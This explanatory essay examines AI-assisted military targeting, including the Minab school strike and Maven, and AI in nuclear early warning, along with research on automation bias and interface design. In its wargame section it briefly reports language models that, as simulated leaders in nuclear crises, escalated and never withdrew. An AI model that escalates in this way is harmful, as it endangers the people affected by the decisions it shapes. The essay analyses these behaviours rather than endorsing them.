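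On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults. The Pentagon had not released its inquiry by late November 2026, so most of what is known about the failure comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN and other news organisations.

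*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's September account of the strike. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Walls and separate entrances later divided it from the military area. A playground and sports markings were visible in satellite images years before the attack, and at least some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes.

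One analyst flagged them in 2019, but used a digital tool that had no link to the main target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on an earlier Los Angeles Times report, adds that people reviewed the building several times but nobody updated its entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office criticised the system in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old.

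Accounts differ on how the old entry became a target. A Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, the language model then in Maven, helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

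These accounts are compatible if the site had been on file as a naval facility for years and Maven then selected it from the files for attack. The mistake would have come from the files, and the software would have passed it quickly to the people choosing targets. A seven-year-old judgement may also look current when it appears on the same map as live data.

Someone could still have caught the error by comparing new satellite images with old ones. Semafor notes that reviewers who did not make this comparison had little reason to doubt that the area was military. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which intelligence staff check the information behind a target. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the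 war, but that it remains unclear whether anyone asked for vetting.

Officials familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the time for reviewing a target had also fallen from hours to minutes. Reviewers probably had less help too, because the Pentagon had cut its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which it had set up after years of heavy civilian deaths in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere. *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth polled top commanders about the cut in 2025 and that all of them wanted to keep the programme intact. Hegseth still made the cut, but by August 2026 the department was considering restoring part of the programme.

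### The missing flag and the ignored warnings

Bloomberg's September account adds that some personnel expected the software to flag stale data. If they stopped checking the age of the intelligence for that reason, they made an omission error, which means missing a problem because the machine did not point it out. Attacking the site because its entry listed it as a military facility was a commission error, so the same strike can involve both kinds of error.

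The absence of a flag is reassuring only if the software checks for stale data. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 target records are stale. If the software flags 90 of them, 910 records remain unflagged, of which 10, or about 1%, are stale. If the software never checks, all 1,000 records are unflagged and 10% are stale. An officer who wrongly assumes that the software is checking will therefore underestimate the chance that an unflagged record is stale by a factor of about nine.

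Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* instead cites CNN sources who say senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. The sources say the commanders did so for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If the commanders saw these warnings and overrode them, they accepted a risk that the software had flagged, which is not an omission error.

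Both accounts could be true of different people. The warnings may have appeared in one program while planners worked in another. Or commanders may have approved a whole group of targets despite the warnings, and the officers who received the list may have assumed from its lack of flags that someone had checked it. Investigators could test these explanations by finding out which screens each person saw.

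A warning about old data may also have been too common to be useful. If 600 of 1,000 records carried one, it would not have singled out the school, and checking all 600 would have delayed the attack. People could also have started ignoring the warning because they saw it so often, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. However, CNN's sources describe a decision by senior commanders, which fits a deliberate policy better than a habit of ignoring alerts.

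### Official findings

American officials have released very little about the deadly school strike in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. The military has not formally accepted responsibility.

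An officer from outside Central Command led the Pentagon inquiry and submitted its findings to that command in April. One American official told Cohen that the report had been delayed since then because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system, which required further examination. About two dozen Democratic senators complained that withholding an unclassified account was unjustified. President Trump said in July that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report.

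The inquiry was separate from the military's usual three-stage assessment after a strike. The first two stages determine whether the weapon hit its intended target and what damage it did, and staff finished them within a week. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, go through all the relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this stage by early July, which they called unprecedented for such a notable strike. Another official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace it.

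Central Command also restricted access to the interviews from the inquiry, so commanders who were still choosing targets may not have learned from them. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". An error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 13 mistakes among the first month's 13,000 targets, and a rate of one in 100 would mean 130. The military cannot tell these rates apart without assessing the strikes afterwards.

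A United Nations mission has published firmer conclusions. According to EconoTimes, it reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Such missions normally work to a lower standard of proof than a criminal court. The finding concerns whether the attack was lawful and doesn't establish which person or program introduced the error.

Retired General David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Pentagon officials also stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. Both statements may be correct, but they don't show that the person who approved the target had the means to find the mistake. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval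 might not ensure control.

### Changes to the checks

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff use more public information about civilian activity near a target, and the procedures for refreshing planned targets before an attack are stricter.

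These changes address the mistake at Minab. A comparison with a public map might have revealed the school, and such a check is easy to automate. But Maven still cannot correct the main database, so a stale entry may come back in another program or a later plan. The new flags also give officers a better reason to rely on the software to find stale data. They will find fewer mistakes among the unflagged targets, and may eventually stop looking for those that remain.

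A bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July would add a different check by requiring commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). How much this would help depends on which sources count. The main target database is not an AI system, but its entry for the school was wrong, so a commander who checked Maven's recommendation against it would have found that the two agreed. A new satellite image would have been a much better test.

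### Five explanations for Minab

The reports on Minab suggest five explanations, which can all be partly right. They make different predictions about other strikes.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence from Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | Mistakes cluster at sites with old records and also happen in slow campaigns without AI | Strong: the 2019 correction never reached the main database |
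| Tempo | The share of wrong targets rises on busy days and falls when the same staff handle fewer | Moderate: sources describe a rush, but the site had been on file for years |
| Staffing | Units that lost more civilian-harm specialists make more mistakes, with or without AI | Moderate: the cuts came first, but no public evidence shows that the lost staff would have checked this site |
| Permissive rules | Attacks go ahead after someone has noticed a problem, and orders or waivers record the decision | Strong if CNN's sources are right about the warnings |
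| Automation bias | Reviewers with time and contrary evidence still accept a target, and check it less when software presents it | Limited: Bloomberg reports that personnel relied on the software, but there is no comparison with other reviewers |

Bad data comes closest to being a necessary cause. If the entry had been correct, staff would have had no reason to propose the school as a target, however quickly they worked. The same kind of mistake happened long before Maven. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after CIA officers mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address.

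But armed forces know that their records contain errors, which is why they have warnings and reviews. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it. His comments support both the rules explanation and the staffing one. If commanders did bypass the warnings, their decision allowed an attack to go ahead unchecked on data known to contain errors.

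Tempo probably contributed, but its effect is harder to separate from the commanders' choices. The planners faced no imminent attack from the school. The attackers chose when to start the war and how many sites to hit on the first day, so they could have left out targets that nobody had time to check. They may have feared that mobile launchers would escape or that Iran would retaliate, but those are weaker reasons to hurry an attack on a fixed building.

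The evidence on staffing also needs a comparison between operations that used AI heavily and those that used it little. Rose and Allam report hundreds of civilian deaths in American operations since the staffing cuts, including missile strikes in Yemen. If mistakes rose in operations that made little use of AI, lost staff or looser rules would be a more likely cause than the software.

A test for automation bias would compare how carefully officers checked the same record on Maven and on paper, but that comparison is missing. More careful checking on paper would mean that the software's presentation made a difference. If officers checked neither version, they trusted the database, or their orders, more than the machine. Experiments on time pressure make some excess reliance on the software plausible, but the public evidence about Minab more strongly supports bad data and a decision to bypass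 warnings as causes. In Gaza, if Abraham's sources are right, the clearest cause was a rule that accepted a known error rate.

### Somalia before and after Maven

One strike cannot show how much each cause contributes, since all five may have been present at once. Comparing many strikes could show more. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, attempted this for Somalia, where American forces began using Maven in December 2017. Maven's developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased after the software arrived, and no evidence that the software had reduced harm.

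The number of strikes that Maven assisted remains classified, so researchers cannot compare strikes that used the software with strikes that did not. They can compare the years before and after it arrived, but anything else that changed at about the same time could explain the difference.

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for American strikes in parts of Somalia. The military reported 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. If each strike had remained equally dangerous to civilians, the increase in strikes alone would have raised total harm by 80% between 2017 and 2019. Better reporting could also make later years look worse, and the types of target may have changed. Colin Carroll, who oversaw Maven's integration, described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars of the time, which suggests that permissive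 conditions contributed to the harm.

Harm per strike would be a better measure than total harm. Researchers could also compare Somalia with a country where the rules loosened in the same way but Maven was not used. If harm per strike rose only in Somalia, the software would be a more likely cause. Without these comparisons, the Airwars finding is weak evidence that AI made strikes more dangerous. It is stronger evidence against the claim that AI had already made them safer, because such a benefit should appear somewhere in the record, although the same confounding factors could hide a small benefit.

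Shabibi also describes a strike in which the software seems to have detected an object correctly. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, most American surveillance was directed at his compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to Barakat, a survivor, the people inside were three farm workers on their way home. Two of them died, and Barakat lost an arm. A more accurate detector would have made no difference, because the vehicle was real and the fatal mistake was judging it to be a threat. The US military rejected Barakat's claim, then opened a second review after the American broadcaster NPR investigated, and never released the results.

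## Could an AI warning mislead leaders in a nuclear crisis?

A leader who hears that nuclear missiles are on their way cannot choose when to act, as the planners of the strikes on Iran could. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one fired from a submarine can take less. In that time, officers have to judge whether the warning is real, reach the head of state and explain the options. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, believed that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

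Retaliating against a false alarm could kill millions of people, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. A country that ignores a real attack could lose its leaders and much of its arsenal. Waiting for more evidence is usually wise before an irreversible act, but a leader who waits may lose the ability to act. The pressure to act quickly depends on how many of the country's weapons would survive a first strike. A government with submarines hidden at sea can wait longer than one whose missiles are all in known silos.

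### Test data on live displays, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet attack. The data came from a test scenario that had somehow entered the live warning system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to President Carter that the staff could not tell at once that the attack was fake, according to the declassified papers in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979).

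Independent sensor data revealed the error. Satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines were working normally and had reported no launches. Radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on the display. Some of this data reached the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, without passing through NORAD's computers. Officials at both places noticed the mismatch within a minute, and an emergency conference judged the warning false in under six minutes. *November 9, 1979*, a short entry on an Air Force history site, reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack. The two figures may have different end points, but both are close to the time Brzezinski thought the president would have to decide.

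By then ten fighters had taken off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war had also taken off without the president aboard. Brown stressed that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been involved.

Newspapers reported that a technician had caused the false alarm by loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the simulated attack came from software tests on NORAD's own computers and moved to the live display for reasons nobody could explain. Engineers never reproduced the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money. After the alarm, it got a separate $16 million test site.

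### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980, a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200.

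Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, give three reasons why the command posts stopped believing the data within minutes:

- The satellites and radars had detected nothing.
- The numbers did not change in the way that a real attack would make them change.
- Different command posts saw different numbers.

Without waiting for this conclusion, SAC ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines about two minutes after the first false missiles appeared. More false missiles then appeared at SAC and the Pentagon. The alert lasted about half an hour, even though NORAD had reported that all was clear. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The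 false missiles returned, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

Brzezinski came close to waking the president during one of these alarms. Robert Gates, a former member of his staff, recalled that a military aide called Brzezinski to report about 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. One minute before he planned to call Carter, Brzezinski learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive places the calls in November 1979. But the hour and the missile counts fit June 1980 at least as well, since that alarm began before 3 a.m. and SAC's screen showed 200 missiles and later 2,020.

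Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had never been close to unleashing nuclear war. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". In 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Launching missiles would have taken many more steps, as the senators said, but the Soviet Union might have detected the American alert and raised its own alert level. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction, an American defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

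The record is also weaker evidence of human judgement than it seems. From January 1979 to June 1980, warning staff held 147 conferences, nearly two a week, to assess detections of possible threats to North America. None was an attack, so an officer who dismissed every detection without looking would have been right every time. Hart and Goldwater themselves asked whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack that began with stray data.

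The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same alarms could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. In March 1980, a Soviet submarine exercise had already led to a threat conference because one missile seemed to be heading for the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have detected real launches at the same time as the false alarms. Such a coincidence is still possible. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that China fired a test missile into the Pacific in July 2026.

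### Petrov and the five missiles, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow where officers checked warnings from new Soviet satellites. The system reported one American missile launch, then four more. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) suspect that sunlight triggered the warnings. The satellite, a missile field in Montana and the sun were in line, and high clouds probably reflected a flash of sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors that looked like a missile's exhaust.

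Petrov decided that nobody would start a nuclear war with just five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also doubted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual. At first, the radar readings were weak evidence. The radars gave at most about 15 minutes' warning of missiles that fly for about 30, so they would also have shown nothing early in a real attack. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, reports that Petrov recalled about 23 minutes passing before he could be sure. Until the radars could confirm his judgment, he had to rely on what he already believed.

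Petrov later told the BBC that the computer had rated the alert's reliability as "highest". He doubted the alert because a five-missile attack seemed odd and the system had been rushed into service, but the screen showed neither of these reasons.

The politics of the time made the warning more plausible. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior figures feared the West might use a NATO exercise that autumn as cover for a first strike. A duty officer who shared that fear might have trusted the alarm more.

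It is less clear that Petrov prevented a war. Soviet forces then planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on their own territory, and at least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm. If he had confirmed it, the most likely result was a higher state of alert, which would still have been dangerous. His reasoning may also be less reliable today, because five missiles could be a real attack if nuclear powers plan for limited strikes. Perry World House quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, on the need for "rationally employable, limited options" to manage nuclear escalation.

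### Pearl Harbor, 1914 and 1962

Petrov trusted his expectations over a sensor and was right, but an American officer in Hawaii who did the same on 7 December 1941 was wrong. Less than an hour before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, a radar crew reported a large group of aircraft approaching. The officer assumed they were American bombers due from California.

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) made the Japanese attack the classic case of missed warning. She distinguished signals, the clues that pointed to the attack, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading information. American officials had broken Japan's diplomatic code and had many signals, but they also had evidence of attacks elsewhere, especially in South-East Asia, and they expected sabotage in Hawaii. Wohlstetter concluded that the signals stood out only after the attack, when everyone knew what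 to look for.

Ariel Levite later objected that few of the clues about Hawaii had been any good. In 1942, when American codebreakers had better information, the navy anticipated the Japanese attack on Midway. If Levite is right, better collection would have helped more than better sorting. Wohlstetter's account still shows a risk of filtering reports. In 1941, software that ranked reports by how well they fitted the expected threats would probably have put the Hawaiian clues near the bottom. But that doesn't mean staff should take every weak signal seriously, since in 1979, 1980 and 1983 the danger was that someone would believe a false warning.

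In *Crisis, Escalation, War* (1972), Ole Holsti studied the effects of haste by analysing what European leaders wrote in the weeks before the First World War and comparing that crisis with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. As July 1914 went on, the volume of diplomatic messages grew and leaders became more preoccupied with time. They increasingly believed that their own side had no alternatives but that their opponents still did. In 1962, President Kennedy's advisers debated in secret for almost a week before he announced a naval blockade of Cuba. Kennedy said afterwards that they would probably have chosen less prudently if forced to act within 24 hours.

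The contrast suggests that time pressure matters, but the two crises differed in too many other ways to isolate its effect. Leaders in 1914 also had a motive to write that they had no choice, because it shifted the blame. The historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had deliberately risked a wider war, and if he was right, haste explains less of what happened. Both crises also lasted for days or weeks. Experiments on time pressure make it reasonable to apply Holsti's findings to a six-minute decision, but nobody has tested whether they hold there.

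### What AI could change

Nuclear warning already depends heavily on computers. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) notes that existing systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their argument from two years earlier that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities and risks.

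One argument for using AI in warning systems is that combining data faster would give leaders more time. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the evidence against the warnings was available almost from the start, but people needed minutes to put it together. If a program had compared NORAD's display with the sensor data and finished the November 1979 check in 30 seconds instead of six minutes, the fighters might have stayed on the ground. Had the attack been real, the president would have had more than five extra minutes to decide, which could have doubled the time available.

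Much of this benefit does not require AI. After the June alarms, NORAD added ordinary software that checked whether outgoing messages matched the data behind them, and a screen that showed its staff what the other command posts were receiving. It also stopped using the format of attack messages to test its communication lines.

A trained classifier might do more against natural false alarms like Petrov's. By 2000, according to Forden and colleagues, Russia had more than 15 years of data on the natural phenomena that can fool its satellites. But the system had only joined the strategic command network in 1983, the year of Petrov's alarm, so a classifier would probably have had few or no examples of the reflection that caused it. AI is therefore likely to help most with kinds of false alarm that have happened often, and people already dismiss many of those correctly.

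The opposing argument is that leaders may not get the minutes that software saves. In the targeting campaigns, headquarters used faster tools to attack more targets. A military that trusts its combined picture might similarly ask for a decision sooner. An opponent who expects this might prepare its own forces to launch faster, which would leave both sides less time to decide.

AI could also hide reasons to doubt a warning. In June 1980, one of the best clues that the alarm was false was that the command posts saw different numbers of missiles. If a program had merged every input into one assessment and sent it to all of them, they would have seen the same number, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation even though it came from a single source. A language model could make this worse by turning erratic data into a coherent paragraph about a first and second wave.

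Whether an AI warning helps or misleads leaders can depend on how the program handles conflicting sources. A program that compares sources and shows any conflict between them gives leaders a reason to pause. If it instead resolves the conflict internally and reports 95% confidence, it saves them the same amount of time but hides the evidence they would need to disagree.

### What the experiments can tell

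No public experiment seems to isolate how an AI warning affects heads of government or senior commanders in a nuclear crisis. The closest recent experiments with military participants, the West Point and Belgian studies, concern the smaller decisions of identifying an aircraft and choosing whether to attack with a drone. Neither group had to consider that the other side might launch nuclear missiles.

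*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) asked British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public to read about a nuclear crisis in which Russia invaded Estonia. Respondents found nuclear threats more credible when an automated launch system backed them, and such threats could make respondents more willing to back down. The experiment tested reactions to an opponent's automation, not to advice from one's own AI, so it doesn't show whether politicians would believe a false warning.

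*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) discusses how AI could make nuclear threats more effective, which suggests why a government might want to give up some control. A threat is more credible if nobody can call it off, but that also means nobody can stop it after a false alarm.

Other studies have language models play the leaders. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) pitted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google against one another in simulated nuclear crises. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model ever chose to give way or withdraw. The paper compares Claude's handling of escalation to that of a sophisticated human leader, finds GPT prone to wishful thinking and describes Gemini as Machiavellian. An adviser built on one model might therefore recommend a harder line than one built on another, for reasons the leader could not see.

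These games are evidence of what the advice might contain, not of whether a president would follow it, and models are an imperfect substitute for people. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and their simulated discussions lacked real disagreement. Telling a model to play a pacifist or an "aggressive sociopath" did not significantly change its choices.

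### What "a human decides" leaves open

The United States has made the most detailed public commitment to human control. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A December 2024 defence law states that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out such a decision. China joined a narrower statement in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

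Russia had made no comparable public commitment by the end of 2024. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a semi-automatic system for retaliating after an attack had killed or cut off its leaders. If the system detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. How much Perimeter has changed since then remains secret.

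None of these statements is a treaty, and a later president can replace a posture review. The wider system of nuclear agreements has also weakened. Perry World House notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It still sees more room for agreement on AI and nuclear weapons together than on other AI or nuclear issues. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, written by an American and a Chinese author, discusses steps the two countries could take.

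If a program reports with 95% confidence that 200 missiles are coming, and the president then orders retaliation, a human has made the decision. That would satisfy the 2024 statement even if no person had examined the sensor data. The 2022 American commitment also covers the work of informing the president, but an officer's approval of the program's assessment after a few seconds might satisfy that too.

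People were in control throughout the alarm of June 1980, but they still sent bomber crews to their aircraft because of random digits, while another display in the same command post showed no missiles. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that countries are now adding AI to nuclear systems without the safeguards needed to understand and manage the consequences. Accurate warnings will also matter to more governments if they prepare to fire before an enemy's missiles land. The Pentagon has reported that China is building the satellites and radars it would need to do so.

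## What reduces the load and the errors?

Human approval protects against a wrong assessment only if the reviewer can find the mistake and has time to act on it. Proposed remedies include better displays, different training and better working conditions for reviewers, as well as a second program that does some of the checking. Most require time or staff, which an overloaded headquarters already lacks.

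### Displays built after two naval disasters

The US Navy's TADMUS programme (Tactical Decision Making Under Stress) studied how better displays and training could help air-defence crews. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) traces the programme to opposite mistakes by the crews of USS *Stark*, who held fire on an attacker, and USS *Vincennes*, who fired on an aircraft that was not attacking. About twelve variables help to show whether an aircraft is a threat, and two or three are rarely enough to decide. For example, officers generally consider an aircraft above 20,000 feet harmless and one below 10,000 feet more suspicious, but many aircraft fly in between.

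In early tests, experienced officers mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and confused climbing aircraft with descending ones, as the crew of *Vincennes* had. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype display meant to relieve officers' memory. It plotted each aircraft's height and distance over time and showed which planned responses were due. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current threat assessment, and the assumptions an officer had to make to accept it. The designers avoided heavy filtering and left the decisions to the officers.

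Eight expert teams each played two scenarios with the prototype beside their usual equipment and two with the usual equipment alone. With the prototype, they identified more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, though not late, when the threats may have been obvious anyway. They also took more defensive actions on time and spent less time reading sensor data to one another, but they did not issue more warnings to aircraft. This is good evidence that a display can help a crew notice threats sooner. However, the results do not include how often crews would have fired on a harmless aircraft, and the experiment could not show which panels helped.

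The programme's final experiment combined the display with training. Johnston, Fiore and colleagues (2002), in *Application of Cognitive Load Theory*, compared eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither. The trained teams communicated better and showed more leadership. The researchers also calculated an efficiency score for each person,

E = (P − W)/√2,

where P is the team's performance and W the person's reported workload, both in standard deviations from the average. The commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who were the only two using the display, averaged +0.20, against −0.32 for their counterparts in the other teams. The other four crew members averaged −0.05 with the training and +0.08 without it.

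Everyone in a team had the same performance score, so differences between roles within a team reflect workload alone. The two senior officers reported a workload about 0.56 standard deviations heavier than the rest of the crew's in teams without the display, but about 0.35 standard deviations lighter in teams with it. The display probably eased the commanders' load, but there is no sign in the scores that it eased anyone else's. The researchers could not assign teams at random, and the teams with the display also had an extra day of preparation.

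Johnston, Paris and Smith report in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that the full set of training courses would have taken about 12.5 hours, so they used a version of about five and a half.

A display can also narrow what officers consider doing. St. John (1998), in *The Impact of a Response Management Tool*, showed 16 Navy officers pictures of air-defence situations for up to 15 seconds each. Some pictures listed every planned response, and others listed only those suited to the aircraft's assumed type. When the list for an assumed airliner contained only five mild measures, officers gave milder orders than when they saw the full list. Their ratings of the threat did not change, and experienced officers were influenced as much as the others. Milder orders are appropriate if the aircraft is an airliner. The shorter list had no clear effect for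 assumed enemy aircraft in this experiment, but it did in an earlier one, so a wrong "enemy" label could steer a crew towards harsher measures. When the display listed every response and highlighted the recommended ones in colour, officers gave much the same orders as they did with the full list without highlighting.

### Why explanations can make people trust a wrong answer

TADMUS gave officers evidence to weigh. Many newer interfaces instead explain a judgment the software has already made, for example by highlighting part of an image or listing the factors behind a score. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that such explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate.

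People may take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, or use the explanation as a shortcut. In one study in the review, radiologists saw coloured maps of the areas that an AI had flagged as suspicious. The maps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas. Complicated explanations add to the workload, and very simple ones can mislead even more. An accurate explanation can also support a wrong label. A program might label an aircraft hostile because it is flying fast and has not answered a transponder query, but both are also true of an airliner with a broken transponder.

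*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured the effect of adding detail to AI advice that was right 75% of the time. People followed 67.8% of the right advice with the plainest display and 77.4% with the richest, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. The added detail made people more willing to agree with the AI, but no better at telling when it was wrong.

Overall accuracy still rose from about 62% to 67%, because most of the advice was right. By the same calculation, the same change in behaviour would reduce accuracy if fewer than about 47% of the recommendations were right. In the earlier air-defence example, where real threats were rare, only 9% of the flags were right, so attaching a persuasive explanation to each flag could make a crew less accurate.

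Explanations are more useful when they make the AI's answer easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An officer can see at a glance from a plot of an aircraft's measured height whether it is climbing, but a paragraph about the pilot's probable intent offers no such easy check.

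### Asking for the person's judgement first

Designers can also use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they see the AI's recommendation. The software might withhold its recommendation until the officer has recorded a judgement, or show it only after a delay. Romeo and Conti review an experiment with 199 people in which these measures reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations did. The participants preferred the explanations, which were less work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and harm performance.

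Asking people for their own judgment before they see the AI's doesn't always help. Another study in the review found that doctors who gave their own diagnosis first sometimes clung to it when the AI disagreed, and trusted the AI too much when it agreed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias. Committing to an answer first does little for people who don't have much idea what the answer is. The method should work better in air defence if the officer has separate evidence to examine, such as the track's history.

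An extra judgement also takes time. If it adds 30 seconds to a 72-second check, a reviewer's capacity falls from 50 checks an hour to 35. With 40 assessments arriving each hour, the queue would keep growing. Requiring it for only one assessment in ten would leave capacity at 48 an hour, so a headquarters could ask for it on the few assessments that might lead to an attack and still keep up.

The officer should also be able to answer "unknown". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice almost stopped people from giving that answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. They gave more wrong answers and felt more confident. Paying them for accuracy helped, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without the AI. An interface that records "unknown" before showing any advice would at least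 let the commander see the officer's initial doubt.

### Practising with a machine that fails

Trainers can let people experience a system's failures before those failures matter. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), 24 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

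The first time the aid missed a fault in the main test, 80% of the people who had only been warned missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. Practice had taught the second group to check the system while the aid was silent. The difference had almost disappeared by the second missed alarm, because both groups had now seen the aid fail, but in a real air-defence post the first miss could kill people.

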